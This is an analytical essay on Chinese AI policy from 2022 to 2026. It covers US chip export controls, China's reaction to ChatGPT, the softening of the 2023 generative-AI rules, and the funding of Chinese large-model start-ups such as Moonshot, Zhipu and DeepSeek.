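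The content of the later policies is more helpful. A government reacting mainly to the controls would probably spend on factories, chip design and memory, and retaliate over trade. China did all of this, and could have done so without any view on language models. In December 2022 it filed a complaint with the World Trade Organization. In 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying products from the American memory maker Micron, and restricted exports of gallium and germanium.

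In April 2023, by contrast, the Politburo endorsed general AI for the first time, and the CAC published draft rules for services that generate text and images. Both concerned the kind of product that ChatGPT had made famous. The export controls had drawn attention to chips, but restrictions based on a performance score of 4,800 gave officials no reason to think about chatbots.

Singer and Sheehan also treat ChatGPT as the turning point, because it showed that China was behind despite years of investment. They give the controls a smaller role. In late 2022 the controls seemed to threaten the existence of advanced AI development in China, and nobody yet knew that stockpiles and Nvidia's redesigned chips would reduce their effect. The two events probably reinforced each other, because ChatGPT gave leaders a reason to care about large models while the controls gave them reason to fear that Chinese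 companies could not build them. Without ChatGPT, the October rules would probably have remained a dispute over semiconductors, like those over ZTE and Huawei.

### The safety community's part in the controls

CSET, the Georgetown University centre, opened in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, which was motivated partly by worry about advanced AI. Its founder, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence agencies' research arm and had earlier studied existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Transformer, citing *WIRED*, attributes the key work on the controls to several people who worked at CSET and in the White House, including Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan. Saif Khan, who had written CSET papers on restricting chip-making machines, also joined the National Security Council.

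Matheny also sat on the National Security Commission on AI, which was created by Congress and chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. In 2021 the commission called for tighter controls on chip-making equipment and a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's spending on AI. Matheny left the White House in the summer of 2022, before the rules came out, to lead RAND, another think tank with Open Philanthropy funding.

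Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, explained the reasoning behind the rules in a speech on 16 September 2022, three weeks before they were issued. He said the United States had previously been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in important technologies, but in advanced chips it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". He gave the speech at a conference of the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt had founded to continue the commission's work. Sullivan called computing, biotechnology and clean energy "force multipliers" and did not mention AGI or loss of control.

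Chinese attention to AI is arguably in part a product of safety advocacy. A safety funder paid for the institute, the institute supplied officials and a detailed plan, and the resulting rules alarmed Beijing. Transformer adds that Biden's policy was partly driven by a belief that whoever reached AGI first would gain lasting dominance. Officials called this a "decisive strategic advantage", a phrase familiar from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. If this account is right, the attention hazard affected US policy before it affected China's.

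Transformer's account is somewhat credible because it does not flatter the publication's main funder, Open Philanthropy's successor. But it wrongly includes model weights among the things restricted in October 2022, when controls on those came only with the AI Diffusion Rule. It also says that ideas about imminent AGI became popular among American policymakers after ChatGPT, which is too late to explain the first rules. Those ideas better explain the tightening of 2023 and 2024, and by then the Politburo had already endorsed general AI.

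Military and commercial motives could also have produced the 2022 rules on their own. Officials with no connection to the safety community had cut off ZTE and Huawei, and in 2018 and 2019 they persuaded the Dutch government to stop the sale of the most advanced chip-making machines to China. CSET itself made a military case for restricting chip sales that did not depend on concerns about AI alignment. Its report *Silicon Twist*, published in June 2022, found 97 different AI chips in the public purchasing records of the Chinese armed forces, nearly all of them designed by American companies.

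The safety-linked officials probably influenced the design of the controls more than the decision to impose them. A trade lawyer might have restricted more companies by name, as the previous administration had done, but setting thresholds for processing power and link speed requires an understanding of how large models are trained. Those thresholds may have drawn Beijing's attention to AI chips in particular, and sooner. Even without them, the ZTE and Huawei bans would have given Beijing reason to pay attention to chips, and it had already set up a chip fund in 2014.

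The controls have also made safety arguments less persuasive in China. Several people Graylin and colleagues met in Shanghai said that if Washington really cared about safety, it would let China have more computing power, because laboratories short of chips cut back on testing first. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but the same American organisations and companies have often supported both AI safety and the chip controls, which gives Chinese officials who distrust either one an easy reason to distrust the other.

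## The state's response to ChatGPT, 2022–2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 but never offered it in China, where people needed a foreign phone number and a way around the state's internet controls to try it. It still changed Chinese policy, because officials could see that an American company had built something no Chinese company could match.

The CAC and two ministries had signed their rules on "deep synthesis" five days before ChatGPT's release. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, explains that the term covers the use of deep learning to generate text, images, audio and video, now called generative AI. Chinese officials had already regulated the technology, but mainly as a source of deepfakes.

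### A shock during a slump

According to Singer and Sheehan, ChatGPT ended the confidence that had made the crackdown on technology companies seem safe to China's leaders. No leader has publicly described such a change of mind, so the evidence is mostly what officials did next.

ChatGPT came out at a difficult time for China's leaders, who had reason to welcome almost any new source of growth. The economy grew by only 3.1% in 2022, its second-lowest rate in at least forty years. Property investment fell by 10%, and some local governments could not pay salaries. In November and December 2022, people held up blank sheets of paper to protest against the COVID lockdowns. Youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023, and the government then temporarily stopped publishing the figure.

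### The science ministry's reply

Wang Zhigang, who had presented the 2017 plan as vice minister of science, had become minister by the time ChatGPT appeared. At a press conference on 24 February 2023, he said Chinese researchers had worked on the same technology for years, but that it would be hard to match OpenAI's results. He compared AI to football, in which everyone dribbles and shoots but few do it as well as Lionel Messi. Chinese ministers seldom volunteer that a foreign company is better at something, so his remarks are more informative than the usual statements about innovation.

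His ministry, MOST, had little new to offer. An investor note from the brokerage Zheshang Securities lists the ministry's 3 April announcements, including an AI planning office and a code of ethics, but the office had opened in 2017 and the code dated from 2021. MOST was also losing power. In March 2023 the Party had placed a new science commission above it and given several of its duties to other ministries.

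### The Politburo meeting of 28 April 2023

The Politburo's meeting on 28 April was one of its regular reviews of the economy. Translated literally, the readout's sentence on AI told officials to attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, create an ecosystem for innovation, and attach importance to preventing risks. The Chinese text also repeats the verb for "attach importance to". Xinhua's *Chinese leadership analyzes economic situation, work* (2023) and the fuller *Xi presides over meeting on economic work* (2023) both translated *tongyong rengong zhineng* as "artificial general intelligence".

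The sentence immediately follows one about electric vehicles, charging points and power grids. The rest of the readout covers weak demand, housing, foreign investment, graduate jobs and the grain supply. The leaders also encouraged large internet companies to "explore and innovate", a friendlier message than they had received in 2021.

In the *South China Morning Post*, Jiang and Feng gave the last few words of the statement too much weight by presenting it as leaders going public with their concerns about AGI. The leaders used similar language about small banks and the property market at the same meeting, and preventing risks is a standard phrase in Party documents. Nothing in the readout shows that they had a loss of human control in mind.

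### AGI or general-purpose AI

Some readers took the term in its ambitious sense. Zheshang Securities told clients the same day that the term meant a machine that thinks like a person and can do many kinds of work. The believer in ChinaTalk's staged debate argues that everyone was talking about AGI that spring, so the leaders must have discussed human-level AI before using the word at such an important meeting. Chinese officials also already knew the term. Irene and Westgarth's *Xi Talks AGI + The UK’s S&T Policy Renaissance* cites a 2019 article in the state prosecutors' newspaper about the criminal liability of "AGI robots", and an "AGI Innovation Park" that Beijing's city government began funding in 2021.

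The leaders may have meant only systems like ChatGPT. In a translator's note, CSET's *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* explains that Chinese writers who use the term usually mean broadly capable AI rather than AI that resembles human thought. The newsletter High Capacity reaches a similar conclusion about the few official documents that contain the term.

Officials' actions support the modest reading of the phrase. The industry ministry, MIIT, made it a focus of a funding round, alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. According to ChinaTalk, the projects aimed to build data centres with 1,024 AI chips by 2025, far too few for a serious attempt to overtake the American companies. Even Zheshang Securities, which had defined the term ambitiously, recommended that investors look at smart cars, household appliances and elderly care.

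The sentence still marked a change, because the leadership now endorsed general systems as a class, only five months after ChatGPT appeared. A week later Xi raised AI again. He wanted to use it to modernise industry, Che Pan reports in *Chinese leader Xi Jinping urges country to seize opportunities in artificial intelligence*.

### Beijing, Shenzhen and the provinces

Local governments responded to the sentence with spending. In May 2023 Beijing's city government issued measures to promote general AI and a plan to pair companies that needed computing power or data with organisations that could supply them. Heide notes that one of the documents describes the need for computing power as "urgent", a sign that officials were already thinking about the American chip rules of October 2022.

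Beijing's city government planned to combine computing power from Alibaba's cloud business and a local supercomputing centre, subsidise it, and give the city's large-model teams priority. If needed, it would also draw on computers in neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei. Nine organisations would start pooling training data, and officials would consider releasing some government data. The city also offered to support research on reasoning, AI that acts independently, and approaches other than large models. The Jamestown Foundation considers this the first systematic local policy to treat AGI as achievable. It adds that the intended uses included medicine, finance, city administration and self-driving cars.

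Beijing's city government also wanted more work on "intent alignment", or making a model do what people intend. The term is one of the clearest examples of safety vocabulary in a Chinese government document of the period. But OpenAI had used similar language to describe the training method behind ChatGPT, so city officials could have picked it up while studying ChatGPT, without reading any warnings about AGI. They required security assessments only for models with "social mobilisation capabilities", a phrase the CAC had already used for algorithms that could stir up the public.

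Shenzhen followed at the end of May with a two-year plan for AI in general, which promised a group of investment funds worth 100 billion yuan. Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for general AI and helped run a competition that drew more than 300 teams. Inner Mongolia, which has many data centres, held its own contest for more than 120 companies. Such competitions reward useful applications and bring businesses to a province, so they are weak evidence that local officials expected a machine as capable as a person.

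### How the generative AI rules softened

The CAC acted before the Politburo, publishing draft rules for generative AI services on 11 April 2023. After a short public consultation, it issued the final Interim Measures jointly with six other bodies in July, and they took effect on 15 August. The Asia Society's *China’s Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* calls the draft a "makeshift effort" to assert control over what the new models produced while many companies were entering the market.

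| Subject | CAC draft, April 2023 | Interim Measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing or using AI to serve the public, with no exemption for research | Services to the public only; research and internal use exempt |
| Training data | Providers must guarantee its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Providers must take effective steps to improve these qualities |
| Generated content | Must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective steps to make it more accurate and reliable |
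| Forbidden content | Providers must retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Providers must remove it promptly and take steps such as retraining, with no fixed deadline |
| Users' identity | Providers must check real names | No separate requirement |
| Security assessment and registration | Every service offered to the public | Services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people |
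| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for some breaches | No amounts; penalties follow existing laws |

The most important change is that the final text requires developers to try to make training data and output accurate, while the draft required them to guarantee it. Nobody can guarantee that billions of pages of training text are true, and a language model sometimes invents facts however carefully its makers train it, so every developer would have been breaking the draft rules from its first day.

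Other changes mattered less in practice. Older laws already required real names for many online services, and the CAC could argue that almost any popular chatbot might sway public opinion. The final text kept the ban on content that threatens the state or contradicts "core socialist values", and it still held providers legally responsible for what their models produce. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, the final text also added some duties, including service agreements with registered users. The Carnegie Endowment had identified control of information as a central goal of the draft, and it remained a central goal of the final version in July.

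A standards committee linked to the CAC later spelled out how companies could comply. Among other things, developers had to show that their models refused at least 95% of a set of questions they should not answer. The requirements were still a heavy burden, but companies now knew what they had to do.

### The lobbying and the rise of the NDRC

Most of the visible pressure for changes came from scholars, who held roundtables and published articles proposing amendments to the draft. Companies lobbied more quietly. Singer and Sheehan single out Baidu, which had released its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to invited users in March 2023 but could not offer it to everyone until the rules were ready and the CAC had approved the chatbot. Baidu opened it to the public at the end of August.

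Zhang Linghan, a leading scholar of AI law, used a Party expression in the title of her analysis, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security". Her argument turned the regulator's concern with security into a reason for leniency. Sheehan's research on the earlier rules helps explain why such an argument could work. He found that mid-level officials, academics, journalists and company researchers had shaped those rules, while Xi and other leaders gave only general direction.

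The CAC had issued the draft alone, but on the final version the NDRC, the economic planning commission, signed second, ahead of five other bodies. In the Chinese system, the order of signatures is a rough guide to influence and affects budgets and careers.

Sheehan, in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, believes that top leaders made the NDRC the coordinator of AI policy in the second half of 2023. He writes that they had decided a regulator concerned mainly with content could not be left in charge of an industry in which China was behind. He is not sure whether the NDRC coordinated policy itself or led a small committee of several ministries, and he urges caution about his account. The NDRC also gained from a new procedure that required officials to assess the economic effects of proposed regulations, particularly on business confidence.

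The CAC adapted quickly. Sheehan reports that it became much more accommodating and began offering to help companies comply. No Chinese official has publicly explained the change, but the signatures and the weaker rules support his account.

### AI Plus and the Third Plenum

Premier Li Qiang's work report in March 2024 listed an "AI Plus" initiative among the year's tasks (*Global Times*, 2024). Singer and Sheehan trace the announcement to a Party economic conference in 2024, but that year's only such conference was in December, nine months after Li's speech. The initiative's name and aim recall the Internet Plus campaign of 2015. AI Plus was little more than a slogan for the economic side of the government's approach to AI until a detailed policy followed in August 2025. *Global Times* also quoted the Beijing researcher Zhu Song-Chun as saying that general AI depended on giving machines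 a "mind of their own", a goal that Li's report did not set.

In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee held its Third Plenum, a meeting that takes place about every five years and sets the direction of economic and social policy. In its decision, the committee named AI as one of several strategic industries, along with aerospace, new energy and quantum technology. In a passage on online content, it called for better management of generative AI. It also told officials to set up a system for supervising AI safety.

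This last instruction raised hopes abroad that China would create a government institute to study the dangers of the most advanced models. But the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and the instruction appears in a passage on public security, near cybersecurity and disaster relief. It could apply equally to a model that escapes human control, a leak of personal data or a banned political comment. Singer and Sheehan note that months passed without a clear sign of a government-backed safety institute.

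### The reasons officials gave

Of the official reasons, catching up with the United States was the most convincing because it was the least comfortable to admit. Wang had conceded OpenAI's lead in February 2023. That June, a think tank under the state news agency Xinhua said that ChatGPT had made China engage with AI faster and sped up its attempt to catch up with the United States, according to The Star's *AI to drive China’s new wave of tech revolution, industrial transformation* (2023). Chinese officials had seldom named an American product as a cause of Chinese action after AlphaGo, but here a state body did so.

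Growth was the reason they gave most often. Jiang's *Chinese state media drums up support for country’s AI development initiatives* describes a *People's Daily* article that predicted generative AI would stimulate the economy and drive a new industrial revolution. People close to policy seem to have worried little about harm to workers. In early 2024, Sheehan asked roughly a dozen Chinese AI policy specialists to rank seven risks, and they put the effect on jobs sixth. The sample is tiny, but the ranking fits the official optimism of the time.

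Risk prevention, the third reason, mostly meant protecting the Party and public order. The Christian Science Monitor's *AI in China* (2023) reports that on 30 May 2023 Xi chaired a national security meeting that called for better governance of internet data and AI, and for measures to safeguard "political security". On the same day, American scientists and executives published a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. FIPA's *China warns of artificial intelligence risks, calls for beefed-up national security measures*, a news agency report reposted by a Canadian privacy group, mentions the two events together. But Chinese leaders plan such meetings well in advance, so Xi's was very unlikely to be a reply to the statement.

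Interest in catastrophic risk grew over these two years, mainly among scientists and senior academics. The government published a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 and sent a delegation to the Bletchley summit on AI safety a few weeks later. But talks between American and Chinese officials in Geneva in May 2024 stalled. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss safety, while the Chinese sent mostly diplomats with other priorities.

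### Does Beijing loosen control when it feels behind?

Singer and Sheehan explain the changes with a theory that covers Chinese AI policy since 2017. Leaders relax control over technology and use it to produce growth when they think China is technologically weak, then tighten control when they feel strong. On this view, ChatGPT began a period of catching up that lasted until DeepSeek's success in early 2025.

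The rules became weaker, and an economic ministry gained influence over a censor. In June 2023 the government announced plans for a national AI law, with a draft expected in late 2024, according to The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation*. It later postponed the law and adjusted existing rules instead. Companies registered 238 generative AI services with the CAC in 2024, up from 64 in 2023, though some of the increase reflects the industry's growth and the late start in 2023.

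The CAC's draft is harder to explain. It came out more than four months after ChatGPT, during the slump, and was extremely strict. Singer and Sheehan say that regulators were following their usual approach, which is plausible for an agency whose main job is censorship. This explanation limits the theory, which may predict what top leaders want but not what a particular regulator will do. The Politburo met between the draft and the final rules, so the CAC may have softened its text because its superiors had made their wishes clear.

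Some softening would probably have happened in any case. Even during the crackdown, when leaders were confident, companies persuaded regulators to use the term "deep synthesis" instead of the more alarming "deepfakes". Singer and Sheehan also suggest a reason for leniency unrelated to confidence. A chatbot answers one person at a time, so a forbidden answer about Tiananmen Square does far less damage to the Party's control than a social media post that millions of people share. Officials may have relaxed once they understood this.

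Beijing did not loosen control much. Some companies waited several months for permission to release their models. ChinaTalk's sceptic cites this delay as evidence against a race to AGI.

The hardest problem for the theory is that the economy and technological confidence declined together in these years, so either could have caused the easing. In mid-December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, the Party promised at its annual economic conference to support large internet companies. That was too soon for a chatbot to have changed the leadership's mind. The slump probably ended the crackdown, and ChatGPT then made large models one of the main beneficiaries of the new leniency. Singer and Sheehan themselves point out that confidence and growth did not move in opposite directions until 2025, when Chinese AI companies looked strong again but the economy was still weak.

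## Money for large-model start-ups, 2023–2026

Private investors reacted to ChatGPT faster than the central government did. In February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's release, Wang Huiwen, a co-founder of the delivery company Meituan, announced online that he would spend $50 million of his own money on building a Chinese OpenAI. By the time the Politburo endorsed general AI at the end of April, other founders had started Moonshot, Baichuan and StepFun. Wang fell ill, and Meituan bought his company that summer.

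Chinese journalists later grouped those three start-ups with Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI as the "six little tigers". Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Zhipu in 2019, and former employees of SenseTime, a face-recognition company, started MiniMax in late 2021, both before ChatGPT's release. Kai-Fu Lee, who wrote *AI Superpowers*, founded 01.AI in 2023.

| Company | Date | Sum | Valuation | Main investors |
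|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | 2023 | over $300 million | over $1 billion | Alibaba, Tencent |
| | Mid-2024 | about $400 million | about $3 billion | Prosperity7 (Saudi Aramco) |
| | March 2025 | 1.8 billion yuan ($250 million), in three deals | not given | State-owned investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu |
| | January 2026 | $558 million | $6.6 billion | Hong Kong listing |
| MiniMax | June 2023 | about $250 million | $1.2 billion | Tencent |
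| | March 2024 | at least $600 million | over $2.5 billion | Alibaba, HongShan |
| | July 2025 | nearly $300 million | over $4 billion | Shanghai state capital |
| | January 2026 | about $620 million | about $6.5 billion | Hong Kong listing |
| Moonshot | 2023 | over $200 million | $300 million at first | Sequoia China, ZhenFund |
| | February 2024 | $1 billion | $2.5 billion | Alibaba, Monolith |
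| | Mid-2024 | $300 million | $3.3 billion | Tencent |
| | December 2025 | $500 million | $4.3 billion | IDG Capital |
| | May 2026 | over $2 billion | $20 billion | Meituan, China Mobile, CPE |
| | July 2026 | $3.5 billion | $35 billion | not given |
| | October 2026 | not given | about $50 billion | not given |
| Baichuan | October 2023 | $300 million | over $1 billion | Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi |
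| | July 2024 | 5 billion yuan ($690 million) | 20 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) | The same three, with funds from Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen |
| 01.AI | November 2023 | not given | over $1 billion | Alibaba |
| | August 2024 | several hundred million dollars | not given | Investors from South-East Asia and elsewhere |
| StepFun | December 2024 | several hundred million dollars | not given | Shanghai state fund, Tencent |
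| | January 2026 | over 5 billion yuan ($720 million) | not given | Shanghai state funds, China Life, Tencent |

Most of these figures come from unnamed people close to the deals, and they often differ between sources. For Moonshot's July 2026 round, *China's Moonshot AI accelerates fundraising push ahead of planned IPO* (Jiang, 2026) reports a valuation of $30 billion, The Straits Times' *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* gives $31.5 billion, and the data company Sacra gives $35 billion. The last two agree if the $31.5 billion excludes the $3.5 billion of new money.

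### Alibaba, Tencent and payment in cloud computing

Alibaba invested in all six companies except StepFun, and Tencent in all except 01.AI. Both were probably unsure which companies would succeed and wanted a stake in any that did.

Among large-model start-ups, Alibaba invested most in Moonshot. It paid about $0.8 billion for roughly 36% of the company, according to its annual report, quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Alibaba emerges as major backer of high-flying Chinese start-up Moonshot AI*. Alibaba therefore supplied about four-fifths of the $1 billion round of February 2024, which a Bloomberg report in Gulf News called the largest single financing for a Chinese AI start-up. A few weeks later, Alibaba also led MiniMax's round.

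*Alibaba leverages cloud business to become a leading AI investor in China*, a *Financial Times* article reposted by Futu, reports that Alibaba made part of its investment in start-ups as credits for its cloud service instead of cash, following the example of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. The start-ups give Alibaba shares and use the credits to train their models in its data centres. Alibaba gains customers that are unlikely to leave, and the credits cost it less than their face value because it has already bought the machines.

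Receiving part of an investment as computing credit also suited the start-ups. American export controls had made advanced chips scarce, so a young company with cash could not be sure of finding enough to rent. But the credit makes the headline sums harder to interpret, since it cannot be used to pay engineers.

### State, city and Gulf money

Local governments became important investors in 2024. Baichuan's second large round included funds from three cities, and Shanghai's state investors supported StepFun and MiniMax, both based there. In March 2025 Zhipu raised money from state-owned investors in three cities within about three weeks.

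Graylin and colleagues report that superiors judge regional leaders on jobs, the tax base, innovation and social stability. A promising AI company helps with at least the first three, so local officials had reason to support one. Graylin and colleagues also found that central and local governments both wanted shares in start-ups, while companies planning to expand abroad often resisted because a state shareholder could put off foreign customers.

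The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, one of two funds the central government created in 2025, started in January with 60 billion yuan. DeepSeek released R1, the model that made the company famous, a few days later, so R1 cannot have prompted the fund. According to the state news site ECNS, the fund is meant to support the whole AI supply chain.

In March 2025 the head of the NDRC announced the other fund, a national guidance fund for venture capital. He expected it to attract nearly 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion) from local governments and private investors over 20 years, for AI, quantum technology, hydrogen and similar fields. The fund opened that December with 100 billion yuan from the central budget. Its rules limited it mainly to companies worth less than 500 million yuan and to 50 million yuan per investment. Moonshot was worth about 60 times the limit on company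 value, so the state's largest new venture fund of the period could do almost nothing for the leading model developers.

Gulf investors played a smaller part, and their money was useful mainly because American investors were withdrawing. Prosperity7, the venture arm of the Saudi oil company Aramco, joined Zhipu's round of mid-2024, and the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority bought shares in MiniMax's listing.

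### The American limits on investment

American venture capital had financed much of China's internet industry and contributed to the 2017 surge in Chinese AI funding. Political pressure began to drive this money out before any law did. In June 2023 Sequoia Capital announced that it would separate from its Chinese arm, which became HongShan. President Biden signed an order on outbound investment that August, and in February 2024 a US House committee reported that five American venture firms had put $1.9 billion into Chinese AI companies.

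The Treasury's rules took effect on 2 January 2025. They ban Americans from investing in a Chinese company that develops an AI model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or one intended for military or mass-surveillance use. Investors must notify the Treasury if the model took more than 10²³ operations to train. GPT-3 exceeded that lower limit in 2020, so the notification rule covers almost every serious language model. DeepSeek's V3, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the limit for the ban, and later models came closer to that limit.

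The rules exempt shares traded on a stock exchange, so an American fund that could not join a start-up's private round could buy the company's shares after it listed in Hong Kong. This was one advantage of listing early.

Singer and Sheehan write that many Chinese AI companies struggled to raise capital without American investors. The limits on American investment probably had more effect on who invested than on how much the best companies raised. Moonshot and MiniMax completed their large rounds of 2024 after American investors had begun to withdraw, and Alibaba provided much of the money.

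### What persuaded the investors

Moonshot's first investors had little evidence by which to judge the company. It started in March 2023 and did not open its Kimi chatbot to the public until that November. Liao (2024), in *Moonshot AI Secures Over USD 1 Billion*, reports that the company raised over $200 million during 2023. These investors were betting on its founder, Yang Zhilin, who had worked at Google and Meta, and hoping that OpenAI's success could be repeated in China.

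Alibaba's managers gave fuller reasons. The company's sales growth had slowed after two years of regulatory pressure, and its new leaders, Joseph Tsai and Eddie Wu, were looking for ways to revive it. Tsai said Alibaba's cloud already hosted half of China's generative AI companies, so any that grew would buy more computing from it. *Alibaba joins Silicon Valley peers like Microsoft in placing big bets* (Zhang, 2024) describes an article in which Wu made his case publicly. He wrote of a "new revolution" in how people use machines and supported Beijing's efforts to lead in AI.

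Wu's article is the clearest sign of political influence on an investor. It appeared on the CAC's social media account on 5 March 2024, the day the premier announced AI Plus, and used the government's phrase about new productive forces. But Alibaba had agreed to the Moonshot deal weeks earlier, and the heavy fine it received from regulators in 2021 gave it a strong reason to describe its commercial plans as patriotic.

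In February 2025 Wu told shareholders that AGI was Alibaba's main goal, reasoning that it could affect or replace work worth about half of the world's economic output. Days later the company promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years, more than it had spent in the previous decade, Fortune (2025) reports. Wu presented AGI as an enormous market and did not argue that it would give China lasting power over other countries.

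Tencent seems to have supported DeepSeek's funding round for defensive reasons. China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $12 Billion Funding Round Supported by Tencent and CATL* (2026) suggests that a closer tie with DeepSeek could help Tencent keep up with domestic rivals.

None of these reported reasons involves Western writing on AI safety. Investors who had read such warnings might not have mentioned them while promoting a purchase, so the omission alone is weak evidence that the warnings had no influence. But competition, cloud sales and Microsoft's example explain the deals well enough.

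### Zhu Xiaohu's objection

The best-known sceptic was Zhu Xiaohu of GSR Ventures, an early investor in the ride-hailing company Didi. In March 2024, soon after Moonshot's record funding round, he told Tencent News that he would not invest in any Chinese large-model company. He thought they had no special data and no obvious use for their products, yet were already very expensive. He preferred small companies that put someone else's model into a product customers would pay for immediately.

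Believers in general-purpose models replied that a better model would eventually replace such products. A company selling a tool for summarising meetings, for example, would lose its business once a chatbot could do the same job for free. They expected the owner of the strongest model to collect most of the profit, and thought early revenue was a poor way to predict which company that would be.

Zhu was not a neutral critic, because his firm, GSR, had been in a dispute with Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin. GSR had invested in Yang's previous company, and in November 2024 it and several other investors began arbitration against Yang over how he had left to start Moonshot. They soon withdrew the case. GSR was also one of the five firms covered in the House committee's report.

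Early financial results supported Zhu's view. In 2024, Zhipu lost almost 3 billion yuan on revenue of 312 million, and MiniMax lost $465 million on revenue of about $30 million. By early 2025, Baichuan was concentrating on medicine and 01.AI had stopped training very large models. But Zhu changed his mind about DeepSeek. After trying its model in February 2025, he told the same journalist that it had nearly made him believe in AGI, and that he would invest in the company if he could, almost regardless of price.

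His objection has weakened since. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue (current monthly or quarterly subscription income, scaled up to a year) rose from $300 million in June 2026 to about $1 billion in October, according to The Straits Times. Those figures come from people familiar with the company, which is about to sell shares. Graylin and colleagues found that most of the growth in Chinese laboratories' income came from abroad. Chinese customers still paid little for text models, much as Zhu had expected.

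### DeepSeek and the slump of early 2025

DeepSeek, the company that changed Zhu's mind, had no outside investors. Neither the state nor China's venture investors had picked it out before it restored Beijing's confidence in AI. Liang Wenfeng funded it with profits from High-Flyer, his hedge fund, which used machine learning to trade shares and had bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the American export controls of October 2022. Liang told a Chinese interviewer in 2023 that venture funds wanted a quick product and a way to sell their stake, which did not fit a company devoted to research.

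DeepSeek's success did not bring an immediate rush of money to its rivals. Singer and Sheehan report that venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost 50% in the first quarter of 2025 from a year earlier. They blame slow growth, regulation and geopolitical uncertainty. The fall looks larger than it was because the first quarter of 2024 included Alibaba's two large deals, worth at least $1.6 billion together. DeepSeek also gave its models away, so investors had less reason to pay for five or six companies building something similar.

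State bodies partly filled the gap. Zhipu made all three of its deals with state-owned investors in that quarter, and state-owned companies and local governments hurried to use DeepSeek's models in their own work.

### Hong Kong and the rounds of 2026

Zhipu listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 and MiniMax the next day. MiniMax's shares roughly doubled on their first day. By June, Zhipu's market value was $95 billion, about 14 times its value at listing, and MiniMax's was $17.7 billion, according to *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). By early September, Zhipu's market value had fallen to $66 billion. The company, now called Z.ai, still raised about $5 billion more that month, including $2 billion from new shares, according to *Z.ai completes around US$5 billion financing for next-generation GLM models* (TechNode, 2026).

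DeepSeek finally accepted outside money in 2026. Tech Times' *China's State AI Fund Backs DeepSeek in Up-to-$4 Billion Round* (2026) attributes the decision to rivals hiring away its researchers, since a market price for its shares would let Liang reward those who stayed. In May, the outlet expected the national AI fund to lead the round.

That expectation was wrong. When the round closed in June at about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), Liang had contributed about 20 billion yuan himself. The national fund put in only about $150 million, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. Most outsiders had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages, with no votes and a five-year ban on selling. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* reports that only the state fund was exempt from these terms, and that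 Liang had told investors he would put AGI research before short-term profit. They accepted this, though Zhu would once have considered it a warning.

DeepSeek's second round, in the autumn, raised 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion). Tencent and the battery maker CATL were again the largest outside investors, and about 30 companies took part. State investors supplied 27% of the money, up from 2% in June, according to a report from *The Information* relayed in *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (杨, 2026). These state investors included China Mobile, China Telecom and the insurer China Life. DeepSeek had doubled its target because Nvidia's best chips were becoming more expensive and because it wanted reserves in case the AI boom collapsed.

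Graylin and colleagues, writing after the first round, called DeepSeek partly state-owned and said its valuation depended on expected state support. The state then held only about 0.3%. Company records in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* show that the second round's investors together hold 17.3%, which implies a state stake of roughly 5%. Expected state support could still matter a great deal to investors, whatever the size of the stake.

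The state also has power over companies in which it owns no shares. Moonshot had to move its legal home from the Cayman Islands to mainland China before it could list in Hong Kong, as China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) explains. Foreign venture funds had long preferred Cayman companies because it was easier to invest in them and sell their shares. In October 2026 regulators were also investigating data security at Moonshot and DeepSeek.

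### Chinese and American rounds compared

The gap with the United States was very large every year, though it did not grow steadily. The table compares each year's largest round by DeepSeek or one of the six start-ups with the largest by an American model developer.

| Year | China | United States | American round as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Zhipu or Baichuan, just over $300 million | OpenAI, about $10 billion from Microsoft | about 30 |
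| 2024 | Moonshot, $1 billion | OpenAI, $6.6 billion | about 7 |
| 2025 | Moonshot, $500 million | OpenAI, $40 billion | 80 |
| 2026 | DeepSeek, $15.8 billion | OpenAI, $122 billion | about 8 |

Mint's *DeepSeek raises $15 billion to challenge Anthropic, OpenAI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have each raised more than $100 billion. The American sums include money that investors promised to pay in stages, and some of Microsoft's contribution was cloud computing. Outlook Business' *China's AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round* reports that Anthropic raised $65 billion in one round in the spring of 2026. That is almost three times what DeepSeek raised in two rounds.

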